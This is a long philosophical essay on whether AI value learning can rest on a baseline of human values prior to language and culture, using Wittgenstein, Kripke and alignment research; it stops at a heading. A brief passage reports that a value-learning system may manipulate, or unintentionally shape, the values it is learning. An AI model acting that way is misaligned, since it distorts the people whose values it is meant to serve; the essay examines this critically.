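# Whether value learning can find a baseline of human values prior to language and culture

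## What a baseline of human values would be

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, words or brains, instead of having designers write the values down. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum largely about AI and rationality, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed it in 2011. The entry describes a learner that considers many possible sets of human values and weights each by its likelihood.

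Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which a system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function gives every possible course of events a number. A machine that had captured what people care about, and could pursue it more capably than they can, would make the world better for them than they could themselves. The function is learned, Shah says, because even small errors in a handwritten one can lead to bad results.

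All this depends on what a value is, and the literature offers several definitions. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts. A value pairs an outcome with a number representing how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about, such as the absence of scorpions from their bedrooms. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and allows intimacy, but only the intimacy counts as a value. Klingefjord et al. contrast this with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's definition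 of values as facts about what is good or bad. Observing people can at best reveal what they care about, which may be bad, so a baseline for value learning would have to consist of values in the psychological sense.

### Why value learning seems to need a starting point

Many values rest on other values. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

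V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value that *o* has for the person in itself. Each Impact term covers a further outcome xᵢ. In the simplest version, it is the change that *o* makes to the probability of xᵢ, as the person estimates it, multiplied by how much more the person values xᵢ happening than not happening. For Miriam, r(vaccinated) is zero, and the injection's value comes entirely from the lower chance of flu. A learner can use this formula to infer values that nobody has ever displayed from values it already has evidence for. But if r were zero for every outcome, nothing would have any value to Miriam, so some outcomes must matter to her in themselves. The learner can't derive that value from further outcomes and needs another kind of evidence for it.

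Such evidence needs interpreting. The same behaviour fits many different values, and looking inside the brain does not obviously help, because, as a commenter on Shah's post objected, one must then know how to interpret what one finds there. A system meant to do better than people also needs some way to tell their mistakes from their choices. If the designers supply the interpretation and decide what counts as a mistake, the system partly learns what the designers think other people value. A baseline is attractive because it would exist in people before anyone interpreted them, so one could check an interpretation against it.

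### The refusal at the well

A traveller comes to a house with a full well and asks for water. The householder refuses. Amina, who is looking on, recoils.

Her recoil is an intuition, meaning an evaluative response that a person has without inferring it from other beliefs. She may be responding to cruelty, to a breach of hospitality, or to the unfairness of one person having plenty while another goes without. Or she may be afraid for herself, having seen how this householder treats people in need. Individuating her intuition means settling which of these it is, so that one can tell it apart from the others and recognise it when it comes again.

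What a machine should learn from Amina depends on which description of her reaction is right. If she recoils at cruelty, the system should treat callousness as bad wherever it occurs, including within a household. If she values hospitality, it would have duties towards strangers at the door and perhaps none towards strangers elsewhere. If she objects to unfairness, it should consider who owns the wells. If she is afraid, it could satisfy her by guaranteeing her own water supply, even if the traveller stayed thirsty.

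One could vary the case to find out, for example by making the traveller a neighbour or by letting the householder's own children go without as well. But whoever designs the variations already has a view about which features bear on hospitality and which on fairness. Perhaps none of the four words is right, because her response is coarser than any of them or mixes several. It is unclear what would make one description correct, beyond an observer finding it natural.

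A baseline is a set of evaluative responses that people have independently of some influence, and from which value learning could start. Baselines can differ in which influence they exclude. In the discussion under Shah's post, one proposal is to start with the person as they are now, memories included, and ask how they would act in various simulated futures. This baseline is independent of what happens to the person from now on, but not of their past. A worry raised in the same discussion is that this starting point is somewhat arbitrary.

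*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum essay, proposes a more ambitious candidate. It identifies human values with the evaluative adaptations humans evolved as a social species. These shared intuitions are firm on some matters, such as opposing the killing of all humans and favouring fairness, but vague or absent on many others. They yield only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked, so a great many utility functions are compatible with it. The essay grants that quite a lot of present evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested hypotheses. Even a mature version would face the difficulty raised by the well example. Evolution may have equipped Amina to recoil at refusals, but calling that reaction "in favour of fairness" already interprets it, using one of the four descriptions in dispute.

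### Three things a baseline might be free of

A response is mediated when something else shapes it or when we can observe it only through something else. Language and culture are the most familiar mediators. Amina grew up among people who had words for guests and misers and told stories about both. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) lists conversation, social pressure and assimilation into a culture among the things that change people's values, sometimes dramatically. A baseline without this mediation would contain only responses that people have regardless of the language and customs around them.

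How people are questioned can also affect which values they report. Amina may say yes if asked whether the refusal was cruel, and yes again if asked whether it was unfair. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when it answers three divisive prompts, one of them a request for advice about abortion. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the resulting statements of their values and reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them than before. The procedure succeeded in helping people articulate their values, but its results are harder to interpret as a measurement, since people could feel clearer whether the interview uncovered a value or helped to form one. *AI and My Values* (2026) has language models infer people's values from casual conversations, without explicit probing. This avoids leading questions,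 but the other party to the conversation can still influence what people say.

The mediation may come from the AI system itself. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has some values while it is learning others, and those earlier values can affect how likely it is to manipulate the process. A system can also influence people's values without scheming. If Amina talks every day for a year to an assistant that habitually describes refusals as "unfair", and the assistant then records what she thinks of the householder, it will probably record a concern for fairness. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that some changes of value are legitimate, so a system that froze people's values to avoid influencing them would also be doing something wrong.

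Evidence that is free of one influence can still be shaped by others. A nineteenth-century diary was written without any influence from AI or a researcher's questions, but its writer's culture runs all through it. Infants have little language, but an experiment on them is still a method of questioning, because the researcher chooses what to show them and what counts as an answer.

### Acquisition, constitution and access

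Saying that culture shapes values conflates three claims. The acquisition claim, which is about causal history, is that people acquire their values through a shared language and culture. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes a framework for the psychological mechanisms involved. The constitution claim is that a shared language and way of living partly fix which value a person has. The access claim is that a learner can find out what a person values only through a shared language or way of living.

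Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose Amina does value hospitality. Here are three ways the rest of the story might go.

Some values may depend on culture only for their acquisition. Suppose a woman learned to care about guests from her grandmother's stories. Her concern is now a settled disposition of her brain, and it would be the same whatever the people around her said or did. A visitor who shares neither her language nor her customs could discover it by patient observation.

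*Constitution alone.* Amina has recoiled at such refusals since birth, without being taught to. But her recoil amounts to a concern for hospitality only because she lives among people who have a practice of receiving guests. A twin with the same nervous system, in a place without the practice, would have a different value. An outsider could still establish all this by watching Amina and the village from a distance. Similarly, an institution makes a piece of metal money, but a vending machine outside the institution can identify it by weight.

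*Access alone.* Her concern is inborn, and her brain state fully determines what it is. But she would show the same outward signs whether it were hospitality, fairness or fear, and no instrument can tell the underlying brain states apart, so only someone who can talk with her can find out which it is.

These three claims have different consequences for value learning. If the acquisition claim holds for every value, no baseline exists prior to culture, but a learner might still learn the values that people have now. If the constitution claim holds, removing the culture from a value leaves a different value or none. If the access claim holds, a baseline may exist, but a learner cannot reach it from outside. Evidence that children absorb values from their elders supports the acquisition claim but does not, by itself, support the other two.

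*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) defends something close to the access claim, arguing that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. It treats alignment as primarily a problem of unequal information between the parties. Solving such a problem requires some means of passing information, and more complex problems require richer means. The paper concludes that sufficiently complex alignment needs language because language is uniquely rich. That uniqueness is doubtful, since a detailed enough reading of the brain would be a rival channel if anyone could interpret it. The argument concerns only how information about values is passed, so it would be unaffected if every human value were inborn.

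### What alignment papers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an audit of research papers on value alignment, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that the technical literature has not settled what value learning is meant to learn. They began with four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After sorting these by citation count and discarding papers that mention value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two team members read each paper against a list of 13 questions, such as whether it defines value and whose values it has in mind, and discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements.

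The table gives the main results and two measures of how much the annotators agreed on the underlying question. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats preferences as the stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
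| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Names no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences. The authors report overall agreement of around 85%, but a plain average over the fifteen items in their own reliability table is about 70%. The headline figure of 79% is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the figure for static values is weak evidence. The finding about preferences is better supported, but three of the four starting papers concern training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and further training favours the kind they prefer. Papers that cite them will naturally talk about preferences.

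*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, also reports that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implementations of value learning as scarce.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, another forum post, argues that the phrase obscures whose values are meant, and whether they are what people prefer or what is morally good. *The ambiguity of human values is a feature, not a bug* responds that a noncommittal term stops newcomers from quarrelling over which values to choose. On this view, that choice matters less than the technical problem of getting a mind to pursue any chosen goal. This is a fair defence for someone working on the technical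 problem, but it doesn't help with value learning, which needs a criterion for whether the right thing has been learned.

Preferences make a poor baseline. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers is reading a language, making a forced choice, and judging AI-written text, so all three sources of mediation are present. Smart and colleagues recommend seeing values as constructed in specific social and cultural contexts. "Constructed" might mean either the acquisition claim or the constitution claim, but only the constitution claim would imply that there are no underlying values for a learner to find.

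A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under better conditions, such as having fuller information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent" extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humanity as a whole. Extrapolation is meant to improve on people's actual preferences, but it has to start from attitudes they already have, so it remains an open question whether it still needs a baseline.

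## Whether an intuition can be identified without a shared language

An onlooker at the well has four words for Amina's recoil (cruelty, hospitality, unfairness and fear) and no obvious way to choose between them. Perhaps Amina needs none of them, because she felt the recoil and could give it her own name and notice when it comes back. If that works, people can identify their own responses before anyone teaches them a vocabulary, and those responses could form a baseline. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains two arguments that cast doubt on this. Sections 243 to 315 discuss the idea of a language that only its speaker could understand, and sections 185 to 242 discuss what it takes to follow a rule.

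### The diary of section 258

Wittgenstein uses "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations. Only the speaker can know these, so nobody else could understand the language. A diary in cipher doesn't qualify, because someone could break the cipher. In section 258 he imagines trying to start such a language. He has a certain sensation, writes "S" in a calendar, and resolves to write it again every day the sensation returns. He concludes that "S" means nothing, even to him.

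Interpreters disagree about how he gets there. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the argument comes to roughly this:

1. A sign has a meaning only if using it correctly differs from merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
2. The diarist can't explain "S" in public words or by the way the sensation shows outwardly, since "S" would then not be private. He has to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation while he writes the sign.
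3. Doing so gives "S" a meaning only if it settles how to use the sign from then on, and so which later sensations count as the same one.
4. Concentrating on a sensation does not settle this.
5. Nothing later settles it either. If "S" means whatever he is feeling when he writes it, no entry can be false. If "S" means the sensation he named before, he is relying on a link between sign and sensation that, by step 4, he never made.
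6. So with "S" there is no difference between being correct and seeming correct, and by step 1 it has no meaning.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Someone who points at two nuts and says "two" might be naming the nuts, their colour or their number, and a learner gets it right only by already knowing roughly what sort of word to expect. In section 257, which *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* reproduces, Wittgenstein writes that naming a sensation presupposes "a great deal of stage-setting in the language". The word "pain" has a place among other words for sensations, but the diarist has no such place for "S", and he may not borrow the concept of a sensation from ordinary language to make one.

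The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, building on work by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, takes step 5 to be about whether the diarist has anything to remember. A memory may be inaccurate, but it has to be a memory of something. A passenger can misremember a train timetable because the timetable exists. If the diarist never established a use for "S", his recollection of that use can't be accurate or inaccurate, and trying harder to remember won't create one. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Many readers have instead taken step 5 to mean that the diarist might misremember what "S" stood for and could never check. That argument would be weak because it would count against every language, since speakers of English also depend on memory.

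Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, sets out three interpretations of the argument and holds that none succeeds. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks that the argument of section 258 cannot be cogent, and finds support in contingently private languages, which only one person understands although others could. The last speaker of a dying language presents a real difficulty for the argument. If she keeps a diary of her headaches, nobody can correct her, yet her entries still seem to be true or false. A defender can reply that she learned the word among other speakers and that its use was settled then. This reply works if the argument concerns how a sign first gets a use, but not if it requires someone to be available to check her entries.

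### What would make Amina's "S" wrong

Suppose Amina calls her recoil "S". A week later she watches a shopkeeper send away a boy who can't pay for bread, and she has a feeling that she thinks might be S again. It is milder than the first and mixed with pity for the shopkeeper, who is poor himself. Whether these differences make it a different response depends on what she named at the well, where she only attended to a feeling and thought "S".

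The first recoil lacks the features it would need to serve as a sample for judging later ones, as the standard metre in Paris once did for lengths. Williams discusses these features in *The Human Form of Life*. The metre stick must keep its length, people must be able to mark smaller units on it, and they must have learned how to lay it against other things. The recoil is over in a second, and although Amina keeps an impression of it, she has no technique for comparing that impression with a new case and getting a result that could surprise her.

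She has a better way to check her entry if she looks outside the feeling. If she decides "S" was wrong because the shopkeeper wasn't being cruel, then "S" was about cruelty, and she has used a word she shares with others. Or she may decide it was wrong because she stepped back and looked for a cup at the well but did neither in the shop. Then she is identifying her response by behaviour anyone could watch.

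Wittgenstein treats a similar case in section 270. His diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure is rising. The sign now has a use, since he can report his blood pressure without the instrument. But it would have the same use if he misidentified the inner sensation every time, so "S" could mean the sensation of rising blood pressure, or just that his blood pressure is rising. Similarly, if Amina's "S" reliably preceded her refusing to trade with whomever she was watching, a value-learning system could use it to predict her refusals accurately. The system would have learned only that some reaction puts her off dealing with people, which could be a reaction to cruelty, inhospitality or unfairness, or could be fear.

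An intuition is a response to something, so it can be mistaken in a way that an itch cannot. Amina could mislabel her feeling. She could also misunderstand the case she is responding to, for instance because she doesn't know that the householder's well is poisoned and that he is protecting the traveller. Value learning has to allow for this second kind of error. If "S" means only "this feeling", it doesn't refer to the householder, so learning about the poisoned well couldn't show that Amina made a mistake.

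By itself, the diary shows only that she cannot fix the meaning of a name for her recoil by private attention. She still recoiled, just as a dog does, and the recoil may have the same causes and effects in every such case. It would take a further premise to conclude that there is no fact about which response it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a stronger view to Wittgenstein, that even an itch gets its identity only from a sharable practice of expressing it, reacting to it and talking about it. If the same is true of evaluative responses, the constitution claim holds for them, at least in the form that a practice others could share partly fixes which response a person has.

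### Plus, quus and cruelty

Suppose Amina gives up on private names and just reacts. The rule-following argument gives reason to doubt that any record of her reactions could reveal which value lies behind them.

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue number series. Told to keep adding 2, the pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher protests, he answers that he is carrying on in the same way. His work up to 1000 fits both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". More instructions won't necessarily help, since he can take those in an unexpected way too.

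Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus. Both functions give 21 for 7 and 14, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If she meant quus all along, her answer of 125 departed from her own past meaning, and she should have said 5. The sceptic challenges her to name the fact about her that made her meaning plus. Her past answers can't settle this, since they fit both functions. She may have learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result, but the sceptic can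 reinterpret "count" as a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contained 57 or more things. A special feeling that accompanied her additions would have the same problem as the diarist's "S".

On Kripke's account, even someone who knew everything about a speaker's past behaviour and thoughts would find no fact that makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". The sceptic therefore doubts that there is such a fact, not just that anyone could know it. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this and asks instead when people may say that she means addition. He holds that they may when her answers agree with theirs often enough.

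The argument applies to values with little change. Suppose Amina has recoiled three times in her life: at the well, at an innkeeper with empty rooms who left a penniless family out in the rain, and at a farmer with a full barn who refused a starving beggar at his gate. All three acts were cruel, inhospitable and unfair, so a rule condemning any one of these qualities fits her record perfectly. But the three rules give different verdicts on new cases.

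| New case | Condemn cruelty | Condemn inhospitality | Condemn unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man beats his tethered dog | Wrong | No objection | No objection |
| A householder shuts the door on a merchant who has plenty of water | No objection | Wrong | No objection |
| One family owns nine of a village's ten wells, though nobody goes thirsty | No objection | No objection | Wrong |

Watching her reactions to these cases would eliminate some of the possible rules, but not all of them. If Amina has never seen more than 56 people suffer at once, her reactions also fit the rule "condemn cruelty to fewer than 57 people, and tolerate it for larger numbers". This rule is less far-fetched than quus, because people readily overlook suffering on a large scale. A system that learned her values would have to decide whether her indifference to a distant famine is a lapse from the rule against cruelty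 or part of the rule she actually follows.

The simplicity of a rule doesn't show that it is the one Amina follows. An engineer will be inclined to have the system prefer simpler rules, which is a sensible way to choose between hypotheses, but Kripke's sceptic asks what would make the chosen hypothesis correct.

If Kripke's communal answer is right, it works less well for values than for sums. Practically everyone who has learned arithmetic gives 125 for 68 + 57, but Amina's neighbours may all condemn the householder and still disagree about the family with nine wells. There would be a standard for saying what she values only where they agree. If they disagree about well ownership, a learner could not find her settled verdict on it, because that verdict would not exist yet.

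### Fixing the rule without a community

Kripke's reading has many opponents. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the paradox that any action can be made to fit a rule, then calls it a misunderstanding. He says that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker argue that a rule and its applications are not two things that a community has to connect, because to understand "add 2" just is to know that 1002 comes after 1000. On this view, nothing more is needed to connect Amina's grasp of cruelty to the next cruel act, although she must first have grasped what cruelty is.

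Baker and Hacker's dispute with Kripke is partly about whether a person isolated from birth could follow a rule. Kripke thinks that Wittgenstein makes meaning depend on actual agreement in a community, and Norman Malcolm also took language to be essentially social. Baker and Hacker hold that language need only be something that others could share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees with them, because a lifelong Robinson Crusoe, unlike the private diarist, lives in a world that does not depend on his impressions of it. If he marks the trees whose berries made him ill, he can return to one, find that it is a different species, and see that his mark was a mistake.

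Simon Blackburn's 1984 paper "The Individual Strikes Back" raises a related objection. If no fact about one person's past determines that she meant plus rather than quus, it is hard to see how including more people with equally finite pasts could help. A whole village's sums also fit quus if nobody there has yet added large numbers. And if the village can treat some of its answers as mistakes, a solitary person can surely do the same with hers.

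It seems possible for someone who has always lived alone to hold at least some values. Suppose Amina is such a person, and she gives up a kind of snare after finding an animal that struggled in it all night. She ties a knot on every snare of that kind and never sets one. Later she finds that one of the knotted snares kills instantly, and unties its knot. She has followed a rule about causing suffering and corrected herself without anyone's help. Williams points out that children can make up a few words unaided, such as "wawa" for a pacifier, but get nearly all the rest from adults. That supports only the acquisition claim, and doesn't show that Amina's knots are meaningless.

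If the solitary case is possible, a person can have an identifiable value without a community, but there must be events in a shared world, and the person must deal with them in a way that someone else could in principle come to understand. Hospitality would be hard for the solitary Amina to have, because no one ever visits her.

Another reply is that her dispositions fix the rule. She may have reacted to only three cases, but facts about how she would react to countless others favour one rule over its rivals. De Font-Reaulx defines values dispositionally in this way. Kripke raised three objections to the dispositional account in the case of addition. First, people's dispositions are finite, so they don't cover numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, so if dispositions fixed the function, a person who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly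 computing some other function. Third, a person's dispositions determine what she will say, but not what she ought to say if she means plus.

The objection about mistakes is the strongest one here. Amina is disposed to condemn the householder when she doesn't know about the poison and to excuse him when she does. She may also be harsher when hungry. To count some of these dispositions as errors, one has to say, without already knowing what she values, which conditions are good for judging. One could instead accept every disposition as it stands, so that she is never wrong. This is more plausible for values than for arithmetic, because values have no independently correct answer for her to get wrong. But a system that did this would count the effects of hunger on her judgments as part of her values.

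Natural similarity might narrow down the candidates for what an intuition is about. The philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble each other, and that more natural properties are better candidates for what people mean. On this view, addition is a better candidate than quus, and cruelty a better one than cruelty-to-fewer-than-57. This rules out the bizarre rivals, if one accepts that nature has such a ranking. But it does little to separate cruelty from inhospitality and unfairness, since the cases that fall under each also have something in common. If any related property is especially natural, it is probably another creature's distress, which none of the three words quite names.

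The most promising reply for value learning appeals to the brain. Suppose a scanner finds the same pattern of activity, N, on each of the three occasions when Amina recoiled. At the shop she thinks "S again", but N is absent. There is now evidence against her impression that doesn't depend on the impression itself. Her brain state identifies the response without any word of hers, and it could do the same for someone with no language.

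Like Wittgenstein's manometer, N gives "S" a public criterion, although a neurological one, so Wittgenstein need not object. But no two brain events are exactly alike, so the researcher must decide which differences to ignore, and will usually do so by looking at whether the activity leads to helping, avoiding or accusing. Recognising that the same response has returned also doesn't show what it is a response to, though experiments could help. If N appears when Amina sees the beaten dog but not when she sees the merchant turned away, inhospitality is a poor description of what N responds to. A researcher could therefore make progress without talking to Amina, which counts against the access claim in its strictest form. The researcher still has to sort the test cases, however, using concepts learned in their own culture. Donald Davidson held that interpreting anyone, even a neighbour, involves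 something similar.

### One form of life or many

The replies all depend on a capacity to go on in the same way. A solitary person's knots have meaning because someone else could come to understand them, and a resemblance helps to fix a rule only for creatures who notice it. Wittgenstein says little about where this capacity comes from, but in section 241 he says that people who share a language agree in "form of life", meaning the activities and reactions within which words have a use.

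Wittgenstein never defines "form of life". In a review of Anna Boncompagni's 2022 book on the phrase, Williams describes several disputes about its interpretation. The two that matter here are whether a form of life is natural or cultural, and whether human beings have one or many.

On the natural reading, the form of life is what human beings share as a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pointing. Most children learn to look where an adult points, whereas cats react in all sorts of ways. Without some shared reactions of this kind, nobody could teach a child a first word, because every explanation would itself need explaining. So children must already have some reactions that nobody taught them.

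Wittgenstein describes some of these reactions. In section 244 he suggests that a child learns the word "pain" as a replacement for crying. When the child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences. In sections 540 to 545 of *Zettel*, a collection of his remarks published by his editors in 1967, he extends this to other people's pain. He calls it a primitive reaction to tend the part that hurts, whether the pain is one's own or someone else's. By "primitive" he means that the behaviour comes before language, and that a way of thinking is based on it instead of producing it. He says that being sure another person is in pain is a natural kind of behaviour towards people, which language then extends. In section 475 of *On Certainty*, from his last notebooks, he proposes to regard the human being as an animal with instinct but without reasoning, and adds that language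 did not emerge from reasoning.

These passages leave room for a fairly attractive baseline. Attending to another creature's distress is an evaluative response in a broad sense. If it comes before language, a child in Amina's village and a child on another continent might share it. A learner could identify the response by what triggers it and what it leads to, not by a private feeling, so the diary example does not count against it.

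Such a baseline would contain little. The traveller's thirst might trigger the primitive reaction, but hospitality and fairness would have to come later, as extensions of it. On Wittgenstein's account, the original reaction is also hard to find in an adult, because words have replaced some of the behaviour from which they grew. When the adult Amina says "How could he?", her words may reflect a primitive response to thirst as well as twenty years of stories about misers. Wittgenstein offers his remarks as reminders about familiar behaviour, not as experimental results, but studies of infants could show whether the reaction exists as early and as widely as he supposes.

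On the cultural reading, forms of life are the customs and institutions of particular societies. Refusing a traveller water is an insult in one society, but may be an act of piety that the traveller himself expects in another, where wells belong to ancestors. People in both societies get thirsty and wince, but on this reading a wince becomes an attitude to the refusal only within some practice of giving and withholding. Value learning would then have as many starting points as there are practices, and no set of evaluative responses would be common to them all. The practice would also determine when words such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate, apply.

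Whether a form of life is natural is a separate question from whether there is only one. Williams argues that there is one human form of life and, in a less profound sense, many. She holds that every aspect of this one form is "linguistified", meaning that language has entered even the bodily techniques people use without thinking, so the single form is not a layer of instinct underneath culture. For example, a grocer who reads "five apples" and reaches into a bin is doing one thing that is both animal and cultural. If Williams is right, human beings have a great deal in common that a learner might rely on, but none of it would be prior to language in the adults the learner observes.

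So finding a baseline depends on two claims: that some reactions are natural to the human species, and that we can still recognise them apart from how language has shaped them. *Zettel* supports both, at least for responses to pain. Williams accepts that human beings are one kind of animal, but her view largely undermines the second claim.

If there are several forms of life, it would also be harder to correct anyone's values from outside. Williams wants to resist the idea that every imaginable form of life deserves acceptance, and quotes *On Certainty*, where Wittgenstein wrote that people who believe one can travel to the moon are wrong and that we know it. Two men walked on the moon in 1969, eighteen years after Wittgenstein's death. The example shows that people can be confident in a judgment made from within their own system and still be wrong.

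### Language games between machines

Some philosophers of mathematics have drawn practical advice for AI from the rule-following argument. They set aside the question of whether a machine shares human values, and call it aligned if it does what people expect when they give it an instruction. No instruction fully determines how it should be applied, so people stay aligned with one another only because they share training, social groups and a culture. Writing more precise code doesn't remove the problem, because programmers too have learned from particular people how to take an instruction.

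They recommend showing the machine how different people carry out an instruction in many contexts, along with information about those people's psychology, social group and culture. The machine could watch people who already understand each other, or trainers could tell it whether its own attempts were satisfactory without saying why, since an explanation would be one more instruction to misunderstand. Alternatively, developers could build separate systems for different populations.

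This approach gives up on a baseline and aims at fitting in with existing practice. It makes sense as a remedy for narrow training data, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because any set of examples is finite. Its proponents concede that their methods cannot settle how to apply a rule in an unforeseen situation. Withholding the reasons for a judgement also makes it ambiguous. If Amina marks the householder's conduct "unsatisfactory" without explanation, her mark fits cruelty, inhospitality and unfairness equally well. The usual contrast between people, who bend rules, and machines, which follow them mechanically, also suits hand-written code better than it suits language models, which have learned from an enormous record of people bending rules.

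Other research removes human language altogether. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, claim that artificial agents can build a language game (Wittgenstein's term for an activity with words woven into it) without starting from any language. They trained pairs of small neural networks to cooperate. In each ten-step round, each agent has a private state, numbered 0, 1 or 2, which it can see only at the first step. To earn the shared reward, both agents must act correctly on their own state and their partner's. At each step, each agent can send one of six signals or stay silent. The signals have no meaning at the outset.

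The agents learned to tell each other their states. In one version of the training, they acted correctly on their partner's state about 86% of the time with messages and 33% without, the rate expected from guessing among three states. Wu and Xiao argue that the signals are private in that they report a state the partner cannot see, but public in that the partner's success or failure shows whether a signal was right. Their description of the agents as starting with "no tokens" is an overstatement, because the experimenters supplied the signals and the reward and left the agents to work out a use for the signals. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) similarly claims that two agents whose code is opaque to everyone else form a community of their own, with success at the task as its public criterion.

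These agents have a public criterion, which may be all that meaning requires, though Wittgenstein might have wanted more. Wu and Xiao leave open whether their agents follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one, and say that the answer depends on one's philosophical commitments. In a further experiment, each agent received a copy of its own last signal, and the program sometimes altered the copy. Agents were on average about 23 percentage points more likely to speak again after an altered copy, but they hardly reacted when the copies came from a different round. The agent detects that its signal came back changed, which resembles noticing a mistake, but the copy contains no information about whether the agent chose the right signal for its state.

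Success at a task may also be a poor sign of shared meaning. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies of such codes do not investigate whether agents who coordinate also interpret their signals the same way. Wu and Xiao did more than most, since they measured what the signals carried and what happened when they blocked the signals. Even so, each pair's code did not transfer to new partners without retraining, so only the two agents in a pair shared it.

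Fenoglio (2026) takes an opposing view in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that when a person talks with a language model, only the person can make an output correct or incorrect, because only people answer for what they say and hold others to it. He relies on the claim that no fact about an isolated system settles whether it has met a norm. Those who think a solitary person could follow rules will dispute that claim. It also has less force against a pair of agents that depend on each other's signals, and Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire the standing to make outputs correct or incorrect within future institutions.

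Even if Wu and Xiao are right about meaning, their result does not show how to identify an intuition. Their agents don't need a prior language because the program has already divided the possible states into three and made the reward depend on them. Each agent is in a definite state before any signal passes between them, and the experimenters can look up which one, whereas nobody has a list of possible states for Amina's recoil.

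## Whether an outsider can tell what an evaluative word picks out

Anyone drawing up such a list will probably start from ordinary words such as "cruel" and "inhospitable". A learner from outside Amina's village could collect hundreds of the villagers' uses of these words and look for what they have in common. If it could work out what the villagers call inhospitable without caring about guests or understanding why anyone would, it would have a description of their values that didn't depend on anyone's evaluations. John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that this may be impossible.

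### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call concepts like cruelty "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate with little or no description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness as an example. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree.

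The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams, whose examples in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) include treachery, brutality and courage. He thought the world guides the use of these concepts and that they in turn guide action. Whether a soldier is being brutal depends on what he does, and his brutality often gives someone a reason to stop him. Many thick concepts also belong to a particular way of living. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "inhospitable" presumably depends on a practice of receiving guests.

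Thick words are more useful to a value learner than ratings. If Amina calls the householder's conduct inhospitable, instead of marking it unsatisfactory, the system can start to predict what she will think of the merchant turned away with plenty of water.

Asking for thin verdicts may also damage the outlook under study. Bernard Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society that uses only thick concepts and never asks whether its customs are good. He thought that once people did ask, they would tend to lose their traditional concepts, along with whatever they had known by using them. If so, asking such villagers whether refusing water is *wrong* could destroy their outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people might keep the concepts and merely stop using them to praise or condemn.

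### McDowell's argument

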